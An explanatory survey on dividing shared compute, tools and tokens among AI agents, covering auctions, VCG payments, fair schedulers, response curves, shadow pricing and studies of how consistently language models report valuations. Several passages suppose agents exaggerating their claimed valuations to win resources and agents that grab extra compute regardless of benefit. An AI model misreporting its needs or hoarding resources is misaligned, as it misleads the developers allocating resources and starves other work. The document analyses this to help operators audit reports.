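# Eliciting and auditing what AI agents' shared resources are worth to them

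## Shared resources, bundles and valuations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool such as a terminal or web browser, and reading the result. People who run several agents at once usually have them share resources such as processors, licensed tools and an allowance of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter model use). When there isn't enough for every agent, the developer, meaning whoever deploys the agents and sets the rule for dividing resources, must decide which agent gets what. If the agents belong to different owners, a platform decides instead. A good decision depends on how much each agent would gain from each possible share. Economists call a full account of those gains a valuation.

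*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of what happens when agents share resources without any rule. On 15 April 2026 the researchers started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write proof-of-concept scripts for security findings. All 11 shared one network proxy and one API key, the credential a provider uses to count and limit a customer's requests. Three agents failed, two from reset connections and one from a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens by then, and an agent cut off mid-session typically cannot recover, so the group lost about 135,000 tokens and a quarter of an hour. The other eight finished because their requests happened to fall at different moments.

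The authors attribute the failures to poor coordination rather than a lack of capacity, and argue that all 11 agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. They don't report rerunning the incident to confirm this. Their larger figures come from a simulated provider, on which 72 to 100 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed once ten or more ran together. The simulation seems harsher than the real incident, since 73 per cent of the agents failed in its replay of the 11-agent run, compared with 27 per cent in the original. The diagnosis is still plausible. If it is right, a queue would have solved the problem without anyone needing to know what each script was worth.

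That changes when the quota runs out before the work is done. The scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues built sorts waiting tasks by a priority label, from critical down to low, then by estimated token cost, then by arrival time. Whoever submits a task has to supply its label. The label is in effect a valuation with four grades, and the scheduler cannot check whether it is true.

### What agents share, and who divides it

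Agents that call a remote model compete for requests per minute, tokens per minute and simultaneous connections. Agents that run commands on one computer compete for its memory, processor and disk, and *ToolSched* (2026) proposes reordering their commands so that they don't run each other out of memory. Agents also compete for access to tools that admit only a fixed number of users at a time. On the provider's side, the scarce resource is often GPU memory. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tragedy of the commons there, in which customers who hoard tokens make the others wait.

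Most often, a scheduler divides the resources by a fixed procedure. *AgentRM* (2026), for instance, puts messages from users first, then tasks that agents have created, then background maintenance. Other systems use an auction. In *IEMAS* (2026), clients with tasks submit bids, the agents that could serve them submit asks, and a platform matches the two sides. The platform must first predict cost, delay and performance, because with language models the task description doesn't reliably determine any of these. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that agents built on a small Gemini model, trading in a simulated market for news, recovered 82 per cent of the accuracy gain that a stronger model offered, at roughly a tenth of its cost. This figure measures the quality of the market's output, so it doesn't show that the agents bid honestly. An agent can also allocate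 resources itself, as when it splits a task among helpers and decides how much of the token budget each may use.

Auctions for computer time are older than language models. Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, described one for a PDP-1, which served a single user at a time. The price moved with demand, and more important projects got better access. In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller proposed to auction every slice of processor time to the highest-bidding process. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, then built a working market on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time by sealed bids, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, which gives a bidder reason to state what the slice is worth to it. Within an application, manager processes split the incoming money among subtasks and could neither create nor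 destroy any. Processor time ended up divided roughly in proportion to funding. But the tasks in those experiments bid all the money they had, so the result shows that money can set priorities, not that programs can value what they buy. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, explain that the pricing research of the 1960s faded because users of a time-shared machine mostly cooperated under one owner and the schemes were too complex for the benefit they brought. A developer with a handful of its own agents may well be in that position today, but a platform that serves strangers' agents is not.

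### Bundles, values and welfare

A bundle is a set of resources that an agent receives together, such as a block of processor hours plus access to a tool. A valuation, written *v*, is a function that assigns each bundle a number representing its worth to one agent, with zero for receiving nothing. Valuing each item separately would not be enough, because an item's worth often depends on what else the agent holds.

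Resources A and B are complements for an agent if *v*(A and B) is greater than *v*(A) + *v*(B), and substitutes if it is less. Shneidman and colleagues give a simple example of complements from computing: memory is useless without at least a little processor time. Model size and tokens can be substitutes. As He and colleagues point out, a small model can make up for its size by writing out a long chain of reasoning, while a large one may reach the same answer in few tokens. An agent that needs only the answer therefore gains little from having both the large model and a long token allowance. But long contexts also take up memory in proportion to their length, so in other tasks tokens and hardware are complements.

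A small example shows what is at stake. Three agents share one processor block, G, and one tool seat, T.

| Agent | G alone | T alone | G and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Agent 1 might have to compile a program on the processors and test it with the tool, so neither is useful to it without the other. Agent 2 needs only the processors, and agent 3 needs only the tool.

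The welfare of an allocation is the sum of all agents' values for what they receive. An allocation is efficient if no other has higher welfare. Of the nine ways to hand out G and T here, giving G to agent 2 and T to agent 3 is efficient, with a welfare of 12. Giving both to agent 1 yields 10, and none of the other seven yields more than 6. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper on market-based sharing of computers, expresses efficiency as the actual total benefit divided by the best possible one. On that measure, giving both to agent 1 scores 10/12, or 83 per cent.

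When agents pay for what they get, their utility is usually assumed to be quasi-linear, meaning that it equals the value of the bundle minus the payment. An agent that pays 4 for something worth 6 to it is better off by 2. Payments do not affect total welfare, since whatever one party pays, another receives. The assumption puts values and payments on one scale, and it is least reliable when agents pay in credits that have no other use. Shneidman and colleagues list possible problems with such currencies: heavy users run out, others hoard, and every newcomer's starting credit adds to inflation.

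Efficiency is only one of several policies an operator might choose. The same authors note that it might instead favour small jobs, under-represented users or its own revenue. It may then need to know less about values, or different things about them.

### When asking is free

Suppose the developer asks each agent for its values, picks the allocation with the highest total claimed value, and charges nothing. If all three agents answer truthfully, agents 2 and 3 claim 6 each, and agent 1 claims 10 for the pair of resources. The developer then picks the efficient allocation, worth 12, and agent 1 gets nothing. But agent 1 can get both resources just by claiming 13 for the pair, which reduces welfare from 12 to 10.

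Agent 2 can then answer with a claim of 20 for G, agent 1 can raise its claim to 50, and so on without limit, because neither pays anything for claiming more. The claims soon carry no information. A payment can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges each agent the loss it causes the others, agent 1 would owe 12 for a pair worth 10 to it. Experiments are needed to show how much language-model agents actually exaggerate.

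*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* simulates the same problem on a larger scale. Ten users sent tasks to one server, and a task benefited its user only if it finished before its deadline. When users gave each task a weight equal to its true value, the total benefit stayed high even under heavy load. When every user put the maximum weight on every task, the total benefit fell to zero as the server filled up, because the server divided its processing among tasks that then missed their deadlines. In a third version, which used a market, each user received one credit per second and could save credits, and the total benefit returned to about the level achieved with honest weights. The paper concludes that the market forces users to reveal their values, but the simulation supports a weaker claim, because its market users followed a formula that spent more credits on more valuable tasks, and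 the paper does not report testing whether another way of spending would have served a user better.

### Rules that ask nothing

A developer can prevent agents from overstating how much they value a resource by not asking them for a valuation. Under first-come-first-served, for example, an agent gets what it requests if nobody has taken it yet. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models on servers, queue requests this way.

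In the example, the outcome then depends on who arrives first. If agent 1 does, it takes both resources and welfare is 10. If agent 2 or agent 3 does, it takes one resource, and welfare is 12 as long as agent 1 leaves the other alone. With arrival in random order, average welfare is 11⅓, only slightly below the possible 12. But agent 1 may take the leftover resource anyway, because it is free and might be useful, which lowers the average to 9⅓. The rule would also treat agent 1 the same if the pair were worth 1 to it instead of 10. Welfare would then be 1 instead of the possible 12 one time in three.

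Equal shares do worse here. If each agent holds both G and T for a third of the time, and value builds up in proportion to time, agent 1 gets 3⅓ and agents 2 and 3 get 2 each. Welfare is then 7⅓, or 61 per cent of the best possible. If agent 1's turns with G and T do not overlap, it gets nothing, because the two are complements for it, and welfare falls to 4.

Even defining an equal share takes some care for real agents, because one task may need a few model calls and another hundreds. Lee and colleagues measure an agent's slowdown, which is the time it spends waiting and running on the shared system divided by the time the same work would take if it had the system to itself. They then correct for load by comparing the agent with an ideal in which all active jobs split the capacity equally. If four jobs share one server and an agent takes sixty minutes to finish ten minutes of work, its slowdown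 is 6. An equal share would have given it a quarter of those sixty minutes, or fifteen minutes of service, but it got ten, so its normalised slowdown is 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that it had received exactly an equal share.

Their scheduler, Duru, prioritises the agents that have fallen furthest behind. Across the workloads and machines they tried, it cut normalised slowdown at the 99th percentile, which reflects the worst-treated agents, by an average of 44.4 per cent. Total throughput stayed between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent of the best existing systems' throughput. Duru does not use reports from the agents. The operator measures the standalone times in advance, with average errors below 2 per cent in the paper's checks, so an agent cannot improve its place in the queue by describing its task as important.

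The drawback is that real differences in importance do not count. Duru would treat an agent tidying up old log files and an agent repairing a broken payment system alike if both had waited too long. Fixed weights help only if the same agent always has the more important work, but *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* argues that important work mostly comes in bursts. An administrator could keep changing the weights by hand, but the same paper calls this expensive and error-prone.

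To do better, the developer has to learn the values. It can elicit them by asking an agent what the pair is worth to it, or which bundle it wants at given prices. It can also infer them from behaviour. If agent 1 never starts work until it holds both G and T, the two are probably complements for it, even if it reports otherwise. Or the developer can audit reports it already has by checking them against each other, against the agent's choices, or against what happened after the agent got its bundle. Suppose agent 1's past choices fit a value of 10 for the pair, but it now claims 13. Its task may have changed, or it may want to outbid the other two agents, and the developer has reason to find out which before giving it both resources.

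## What an AI agent's valuation measures

In the earlier example, agent 1's past choices fit a value of 10 for the pair of resources, but it claimed 13. Both numbers are measures of what the pair is worth to the agent, in different senses. Two other senses matter as much: what the developer has decided the finished task is worth, and how much the resources improve the agent's chance of finishing it.

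### Four values for one agent

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and decides that a working fix is worth 10. This assigned value applies to the outcome and does not by itself determine what any resource is worth. Suppose the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time with its ordinary compute allowance and 60 per cent with an extra block of compute. The block's productive value is the expected gain in assigned value from having it, which is (0.6 − 0.5) × 10 = 1.

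The agent's choices can imply a very different value. Suppose it can buy the block with credits that it could otherwise save for later tasks, and it always buys, even at a price of 12. Its implicit valuation is the set of numbers that best predicts its choices, so the block's implicit value must be above 12, which is more than the fix itself is worth. (If the block were free, always taking it would show only that the agent prefers more compute to less.) When the developer asks what the block is worth, the agent answers 9, which is its reported valuation.

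A developer who wants the most from the compute should allocate it by productive value. Suppose a second agent has a task worth 5, and the block would raise its success rate from 0.2 to 0.5. The block's productive value is then 1.5 with the second agent and only 1 with the coding agent. But if the second agent bids and reports 1.5, a developer who uses any of the other three numbers will give the block to the coding agent and lose 0.5 in productive value.

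The agent may have answered 9 because it gave roughly the value of the task instead of the value of the block, because it overestimates how much compute raises its success rate, or because it is exaggerating to get the block. It may also have no stable valuation, in which case a differently worded question would get a different answer.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that mistaken beliefs alone can push an implicit valuation well above productive value. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar if the model completed a programming task and cost it a dollar if it failed. They picked the tasks so that a model had an even chance of solving each one, which meant that accepting every contract earned nothing on average. A model that puts its chances at 80 per cent expects to gain 60 cents from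 such a contract. The models' decisions roughly maximised expected utility given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

### Is there anything to elicit?

A developer who sets an agent's objective may seem to have no reason to ask the agent what a fix is worth, since the agent would only repeat the number the developer chose. The developer decided that the fix is worth 10, and the agent has no separate interest that the developer needs to respect.

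One reply is that the assigned value doesn't determine the productive value, and the agent may have local information about its task. A coding agent, for example, has read the repository, seen which tests fail and perhaps tried a fix. It is less clear whether the agent can use this information to predict how much it will need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let eight models inspect 500 programming tasks and predict how many tokens each task would take. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its needs. An agent with this bias will tend to overvalue a small allowance, because it expects to finish within it, and undervalue any additional tokens.

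Agents also overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, judging its finished work, estimated its success rate at 77 per cent when the true rate was 22 per cent. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on terminal tasks before acting, and all were overconfident. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

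Overconfidence need not distort the value of extra compute. If the coding agent expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time without the block and 90 per cent with it, those estimates can both be too high by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them correct. But overconfidence does distort the value of a whole bundle compared with nothing. An agent with no compute is certain to fail and presumably knows it, so no matching error offsets its overestimate of how often it would succeed with the bundle.

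The forecasts still contain some information. Most models that Barkan and colleagues tested were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of their token use with those of a statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs. Before GPT-5.4 started on a set of software repairs, the predictor was off by 144,000 tokens on average and the agent by 152,000. Once work was under way, the errors fell to 80,000 and 126,000. The agent's forecast was therefore closest to the predictor's in accuracy at the start, when a developer has the least other information. Even then, the agent was overconfident: its 90 per cent ranges contained only 52.7 per cent of outcomes, compared with 82 per cent for the predictor's.

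Another reply is that training may not instil the assigned objective. If taking extra compute was never penalised in training, an agent that always takes it would have scored as well as one that weighs it against the gain, so training would not have favoured the second. The contract experiment contains a mild example. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, although its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues read this as risk aversion, which the payoffs did not warrant. This reply gives the developer a reason to learn the implicit valuation, because it predicts how the agent will bid and use its resources, but no reason to allocate by it, because a preference for compute acquired by accident in training does not make the compute more useful.

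The objection is weakest when the agents belong to different owners. A platform can perhaps measure that a customer's agent succeeds 10 per cent more often with the block. But the platform did not set the task's value, and test runs cannot show what a success is worth to the customer. The customer has to supply that value through a report or a bid, and may gain by overstating it.

The objection largely holds when one developer owns all the agents, repeatedly gives them similar tasks, and can check the results. The developer still has to measure productive value from outcomes, but it doesn't need to ask the agents, because their opinions add little to a good measurement.

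### Response curves

A response curve is an agent's measured success rate on a task as a function of the resources it receives. The developer runs the agent several times at each of several allowances and counts the successes. The productive value of an allowance is the increase in success rate over a zero allowance, multiplied by the assigned value. He et al. treat tokens as a factor of production, like capital or labour, and in those terms the curve is a production function in which only one input varies.

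Accurate curves take many runs. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran each problem five times at each of five budget levels. With five runs and a true success rate near one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, too large for such a curve to reveal that the coding agent improves from 0.5 to 0.6. It would take about 200 runs at each allowance for that difference to be twice its standard error. The developer can pool similar tasks to get more runs, but pooling averages away whatever is specific to the current task, which an agent with local information might know. Bundles are harder still to measure, because five levels each of compute and tool access give 25 combinations. If the two are complements, separate curves for each will miss the value of having both.

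Agents' past token use can be a badly misleading substitute for the experiment, because hard tasks cause both high token use and failure. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. When the researchers ran the same agent on the same task four times, accuracy rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, and the high-token runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A response curve avoids part of this problem because the developer sets the token allowance, whereas in the logs the agent's difficulties determine how many tokens it uses.

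### The shadow price of a token

Even with a curve for each task, the developer still has to divide a fixed number of tokens among the tasks. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single hypothetical price per token. For each task, its method, CLEAR, finds the token allowance that maximizes the value of the result minus the total price of the tokens. It then adjusts the price per token until the allowances add up to the budget. Economists call the resulting price the shadow price. It measures how much total value would rise if the budget grew by one token.

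CLEAR assumes that every task has a curve of the same shape. Up to a threshold *τ*, tokens bring nothing, because the model has not got far enough to answer. Past the threshold, the value of *t* tokens is

*φ*(*t*) = *α*(*t* − *τ*) · exp(−*β*(*t* − *τ*)).

Here *α* is how steeply value rises at first, and *β* is how quickly the returns fade. Value peaks 1/*β* tokens past the threshold and then declines. At a price of *λ* per token, the best allowance is where the curve's slope equals *λ*. The task receives that allowance only if its value there exceeds the cost of all its tokens, including those below the threshold. Otherwise it receives none, and CLEAR abandons it.

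Take three tasks, A, B and C, with thresholds of 100, 300 and 1,200 tokens. Each reaches a peak value of 10 at 400 tokens past its threshold, and the budget is 1,000 tokens. CLEAR looks for the price by repeatedly halving a range. It tries the middle of the range, moves up if demand exceeds the budget, and moves down if not. Three of the prices it might try give these demands:

| Price per 100 tokens | A | B | C | Total demand |
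|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 304 | 0 | 0 | 304 |
| 0.50 | 432 | 632 | 1,532 | 2,596 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 1,000 |

At a price of 0.80, A and B each produce a value of 9.6, for a total of 19.3. Equal shares of 333 tokens would produce a total of only 10.9, because C would use its share without reaching its threshold and B would barely pass its own.

A unique price makes demand equal the budget only as long as no task switches between zero and a positive allowance, although Wan and colleagues state that it always does. In the example, C enters when the price falls to about 0.64, and total demand jumps from roughly 1,030 tokens to 2,550, so no price makes demand equal a budget of 1,500. Demand jumps because C's first 1,200 tokens are complements, meaning they are worthless unless it gets all of them. The loss can be small, since CLEAR keeps an allocation that fits the budget and can hand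 out the remainder afterwards. Here A and B would get a total value of 19.5 even without the remainder, compared with a best possible total of 20.

In practice, CLEAR uses a small language model to predict the length of the solution from the question, and takes this prediction as the threshold instead of measuring a curve for each task. All questions share the same *α* and *β*, and all correct answers count equally. The method still helped a great deal when tokens were scarce. With an average of 256 tokens per question on a mixed set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 3.0 per cent correctly under equal shares and 14.6 per cent under CLEAR. At 2,048 tokens per question, the two methods' scores differed by only 1.2 percentage points.

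Little of the gain seems to come from the price itself. A simpler rule, which funded the questions with the shortest predicted solutions and dropped the rest, reached 14.2 per cent. Refusing questions that the model could not finish within the budget mattered most. Better predictions might add more, since a rule given the true solution lengths reached 19.0 per cent.

### Six problems under one budget

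CLEAR divides the budget from outside the model, while Wang and colleagues built R³-Bench to test how well models divide it themselves. Each test is a contest of six problems, three easy, two medium and one hard, in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning. The model decides which problems to attempt and how much of a shared budget to use on each. The researchers ran 50 contests in each subject, five times each. In the tool-free setting, the budget limits how many tokens the model writes. In the agentic setting, it limits how many commands the model runs to compute something, and reading files and recording answers don't count.

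Models differ in how much they usually write or do, so the researchers first measured how much each one used without a budget. They then set its budget at 20 per cent of that amount (strong pressure) or 80 per cent (moderate pressure).

For comparison, they computed what the same budget could have achieved. They had already run each problem on its own at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the natural use for a whole contest, which gave them a response curve for each problem. An offline procedure, the oracle, then assigned each problem one of these five levels or nothing, choosing the combination within the budget that had the most expected correct answers. This is a knapsack problem, but with six options for each of six problems there are only 46,656 combinations, so the oracle tries them all.

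The oracle beat the model's own allocation in 71 of 72 comparisons (six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects) and tied it in the other. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six across the three subjects, with the model's own result first and the oracle's second.

| Model | Tool-free, 20% | Tool-free, 80% | Agentic, 20% | Agentic, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
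| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

Some of the budgets were tiny. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning switched off, so their natural use was low. At 20 per cent, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles. The only tie came from Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic mathematics, where it had one paid command for the whole contest and so almost nothing to allocate.

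The oracle also chooses using the results of 150 separate runs on the six problems, whereas the model has no earlier results to go on. Wang and colleagues therefore call it a diagnostic, not a policy that anyone could run. Because the oracle picks the problems that did best in only five runs per level, luck also raises its score. Suppose the budget covers three of six problems and the model has an even chance of solving each. Any choice would yield at most 1.5 correct answers on average, but an oracle that picks the three best records from five runs would be credited with about 1.96. In the tool-free setting, the average gap between oracle and model was 1.16 answers. Luck of this kind could explain a fair part of that average, though probably not the largest gaps.

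The comparison with equal shares does not depend on choosing problems well. Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model had solved it in a separate run using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. They report in their abstract that this equal-allocation replay beat three of the six models in the tool-free setting at 80 per cent, but their results section names four. The replay favours equal shares because one success in any of the separate runs is enough, and at least ten of those runs had limits below the equal share. Over ten such runs, a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem would get credit for it about 65 per cent of the time, while its contest score would reflect the one-in-ten chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that equal shares would have served these models better.

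How the models spent their budgets is better evidence that they judge their own needs poorly. The problems came in random order, so a model that spent according to need would have used about a sixth of its tokens on the first problem. In the tool-free setting with the 20 per cent budget, the models used between 20.5 and 52.9 per cent on it, and accuracy fell from the first position to the last for every model at both budgets. Prompt length seems to explain little of the loss. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

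In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat, a model outside the main six, used all ten of its commands on an easy problem and failed to solve it. It never opened the other five problems, though it had solved four of them with two commands each when given each one separately. A developer who inferred the model's valuations from its command use here would conclude that the failed problem was worth more to it than the other five combined.

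The models in these experiments were never asked what a larger budget was worth to them, so the results don't measure reported valuations. But a model that can't identify which of its own problems needs the tokens is unlikely to give another party an accurate valuation. Its report could be sincere and still need checking against outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the models in the agentic setting at 20 per cent with a fixed rule that made the agent use one command on every problem before using a second on any of them. In programming, where a compiler or a test quickly shows whether an attempt is promising, all three models improved, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, compared with 4.90 for the oracle. In mathematics, the same rule lowered GLM-5.2's score from 4.48 to 4.04.

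## Whether an agent's answers fit a single valuation

Checking an agent's reports against outcomes requires finished tasks, usually many of them. Before any tasks are finished, a developer can ask about the same bundles in several ways and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose agent 1 says that the processor block G and the tool seat T are worth 10 together, and that G alone is worth nothing. It should then also say that adding T to G is worth 10. If it says 13, no valuation fits all three answers. Passing this check doesn't show that the numbers are right, since an agent that consistently valued the pair at 50 would also pass. If an agent fails, the developer has to decide which of its answers to use.

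### Noise, wording and contradiction

Some disagreement between answers is random. A language model normally draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same question may get 9 on one call and 11 on the next. Averaging over repeated calls reduces this randomness. If single answers have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 15 calls has a standard error of about 0.8, and the average of 60 calls about 0.4.

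Answers can also depend on the wording of a question or the order of its options. Repeating the question does not remove these effects, because the wording and order stay the same. To correct for order, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed models each pair of options twice, with the positions swapped, and took half the difference between the two results. Suppose a model favours option X by 0.5, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. The first option then leads by 2.5 when it is X and by 1.5 when it is the other option. Half the difference between these leads is 0.5, which is X's true lead. The correction is exact only if the bonus is the same in both orders. Wording is harder to correct, because a question has no single opposite wording, and an average over several wordings depends on which ones the developer thought of.

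Finally, the answers can contradict each other even after averaging over calls, orders and wordings, and more calls would make the contradiction more certain. For example, Agent 1 might average 10 for the pair, 0 for G, and 13 for adding T to G, however the developer phrases the questions, but the last two averages imply 13 for the pair.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put this into a formula. They write the answer to question *c* on call *i* as

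*Y*ᵢ(*c*) = *m*(*c*) + *δ*(*c*) + *ε*ᵢ(*c*).

Here *m*(*c*) is the answer implied by the valuation that best fits all the answers, *δ*(*c*) is a persistent discrepancy from it, and *ε*ᵢ(*c*) is random error that averages zero. More calls reduce the effect of *ε* but do not change *δ*. A wording adds to *δ* only if it distorts the answers in a way no single valuation can fit. A wording that raised every value by 30 per cent would leave *δ* at zero, because the raised values also form a consistent valuation.

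### The case for a single scale

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from simple choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, which had to pick the event they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

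They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats inconsistent choices as noise around a stable scale. Each option *o* has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*o*) and variance *σ*²(*o*). The chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

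where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 1, the chooser takes *x* 76 per cent of the time. If the means differ by 2, it takes *x* 92 per cent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the *μ* and *σ* that best reproduce the observed choice rates. If one scale really lies behind the choices, it should also predict choices between pairs that the researchers left out of the fit.

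A valuation can be fitted without comparing every pair of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 calls, but Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of pairs and then added those whose options had similar fitted means or few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which gives every option the same variance, made 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, about a tenth of the number of possible pairs.

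In *Utility Engineering*, the fitted scale predicted choices more accurately for larger models. For the largest, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar results for seven newer models. Scales fitted to their choices on four topics predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, with a minimum of 88.9 per cent. However, the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

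Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings, different option labels and questions with typing errors. The correlations stayed high when the question followed a long software-engineering problem, which is perhaps the closest condition to asking an agent in the middle of a task. Larger models also rated a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This comparison depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

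These results are less useful for dividing resources than they seem, because the fitted scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A developer therefore can't add one agent's fitted utilities to another's until something like a price in credits ties them to a common unit. Correlations don't detect changes in scale either. If a new phrasing raised every value by 30 per cent, the new values would correlate perfectly with the old ones, even though agent 1's value for the pair would have risen from 10 to 13.

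Held-out accuracy is also a forgiving measure, because it counts only which option the model chose more often. If options had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a chooser that guessed whenever two values were within 0.05 of each other would still pick the better option in about 95 per cent of random pairs. All its errors would be between options with similar values, and those are the comparisons where accurate values matter when agents compete for a scarce resource.

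### Rankings that do not hold together

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after discarding those whose order was doubtful. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. Against the same statement, a coherent model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one. Similarly, an agent that prefers four processor hours to a tool seat should not prefer the tool seat to five hours.

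Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step curves never fell. The models' choices still depended on the steps. When they compared two steps of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A regression on the step's position predicted held-out choices well, with an average AUC of 91.8 per cent. (AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a case where the model chose the step than to one where it did not.) So a model can choose five hours over four in a direct comparison, but fail to reflect that preference when it compares each with a tool seat.

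Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest gained most, going from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning. Larger models didn't always score higher, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off.

The 59.5 per cent figure is a rough measure. A curve fails if a single answer out of 20 goes the wrong way at one step, which random variation could cause, but a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58 per cent, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the steps.

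*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested more directly whether noise around one ordering could explain inconsistent choices. The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if a chooser takes *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, it should take *x* over *z* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70 and 80 per cent, it should take *x* over *z* at least 80 per cent of the time.

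Researchers gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with equal noise on every option could produce. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time, so changes of format did not cause them. For example, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored the old woman over the athlete.

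Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model draws on several orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose it answers from one of three orderings with equal probability: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. A statistical mixture of up to five orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. Answers to factual questions could also reflect several orderings. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the orderings that ranked Denver third among 50 American cities by population had 41 per cent of the weight, while the single ordering with the most weight ranked it 41st.

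If agents' valuations work like this, an average can be misleading even when it is precise. An agent that values a bundle at 6 on half its calls and at 14 on the other half averages 10, a value it never gives. The developer would notice this only by looking at the individual answers.

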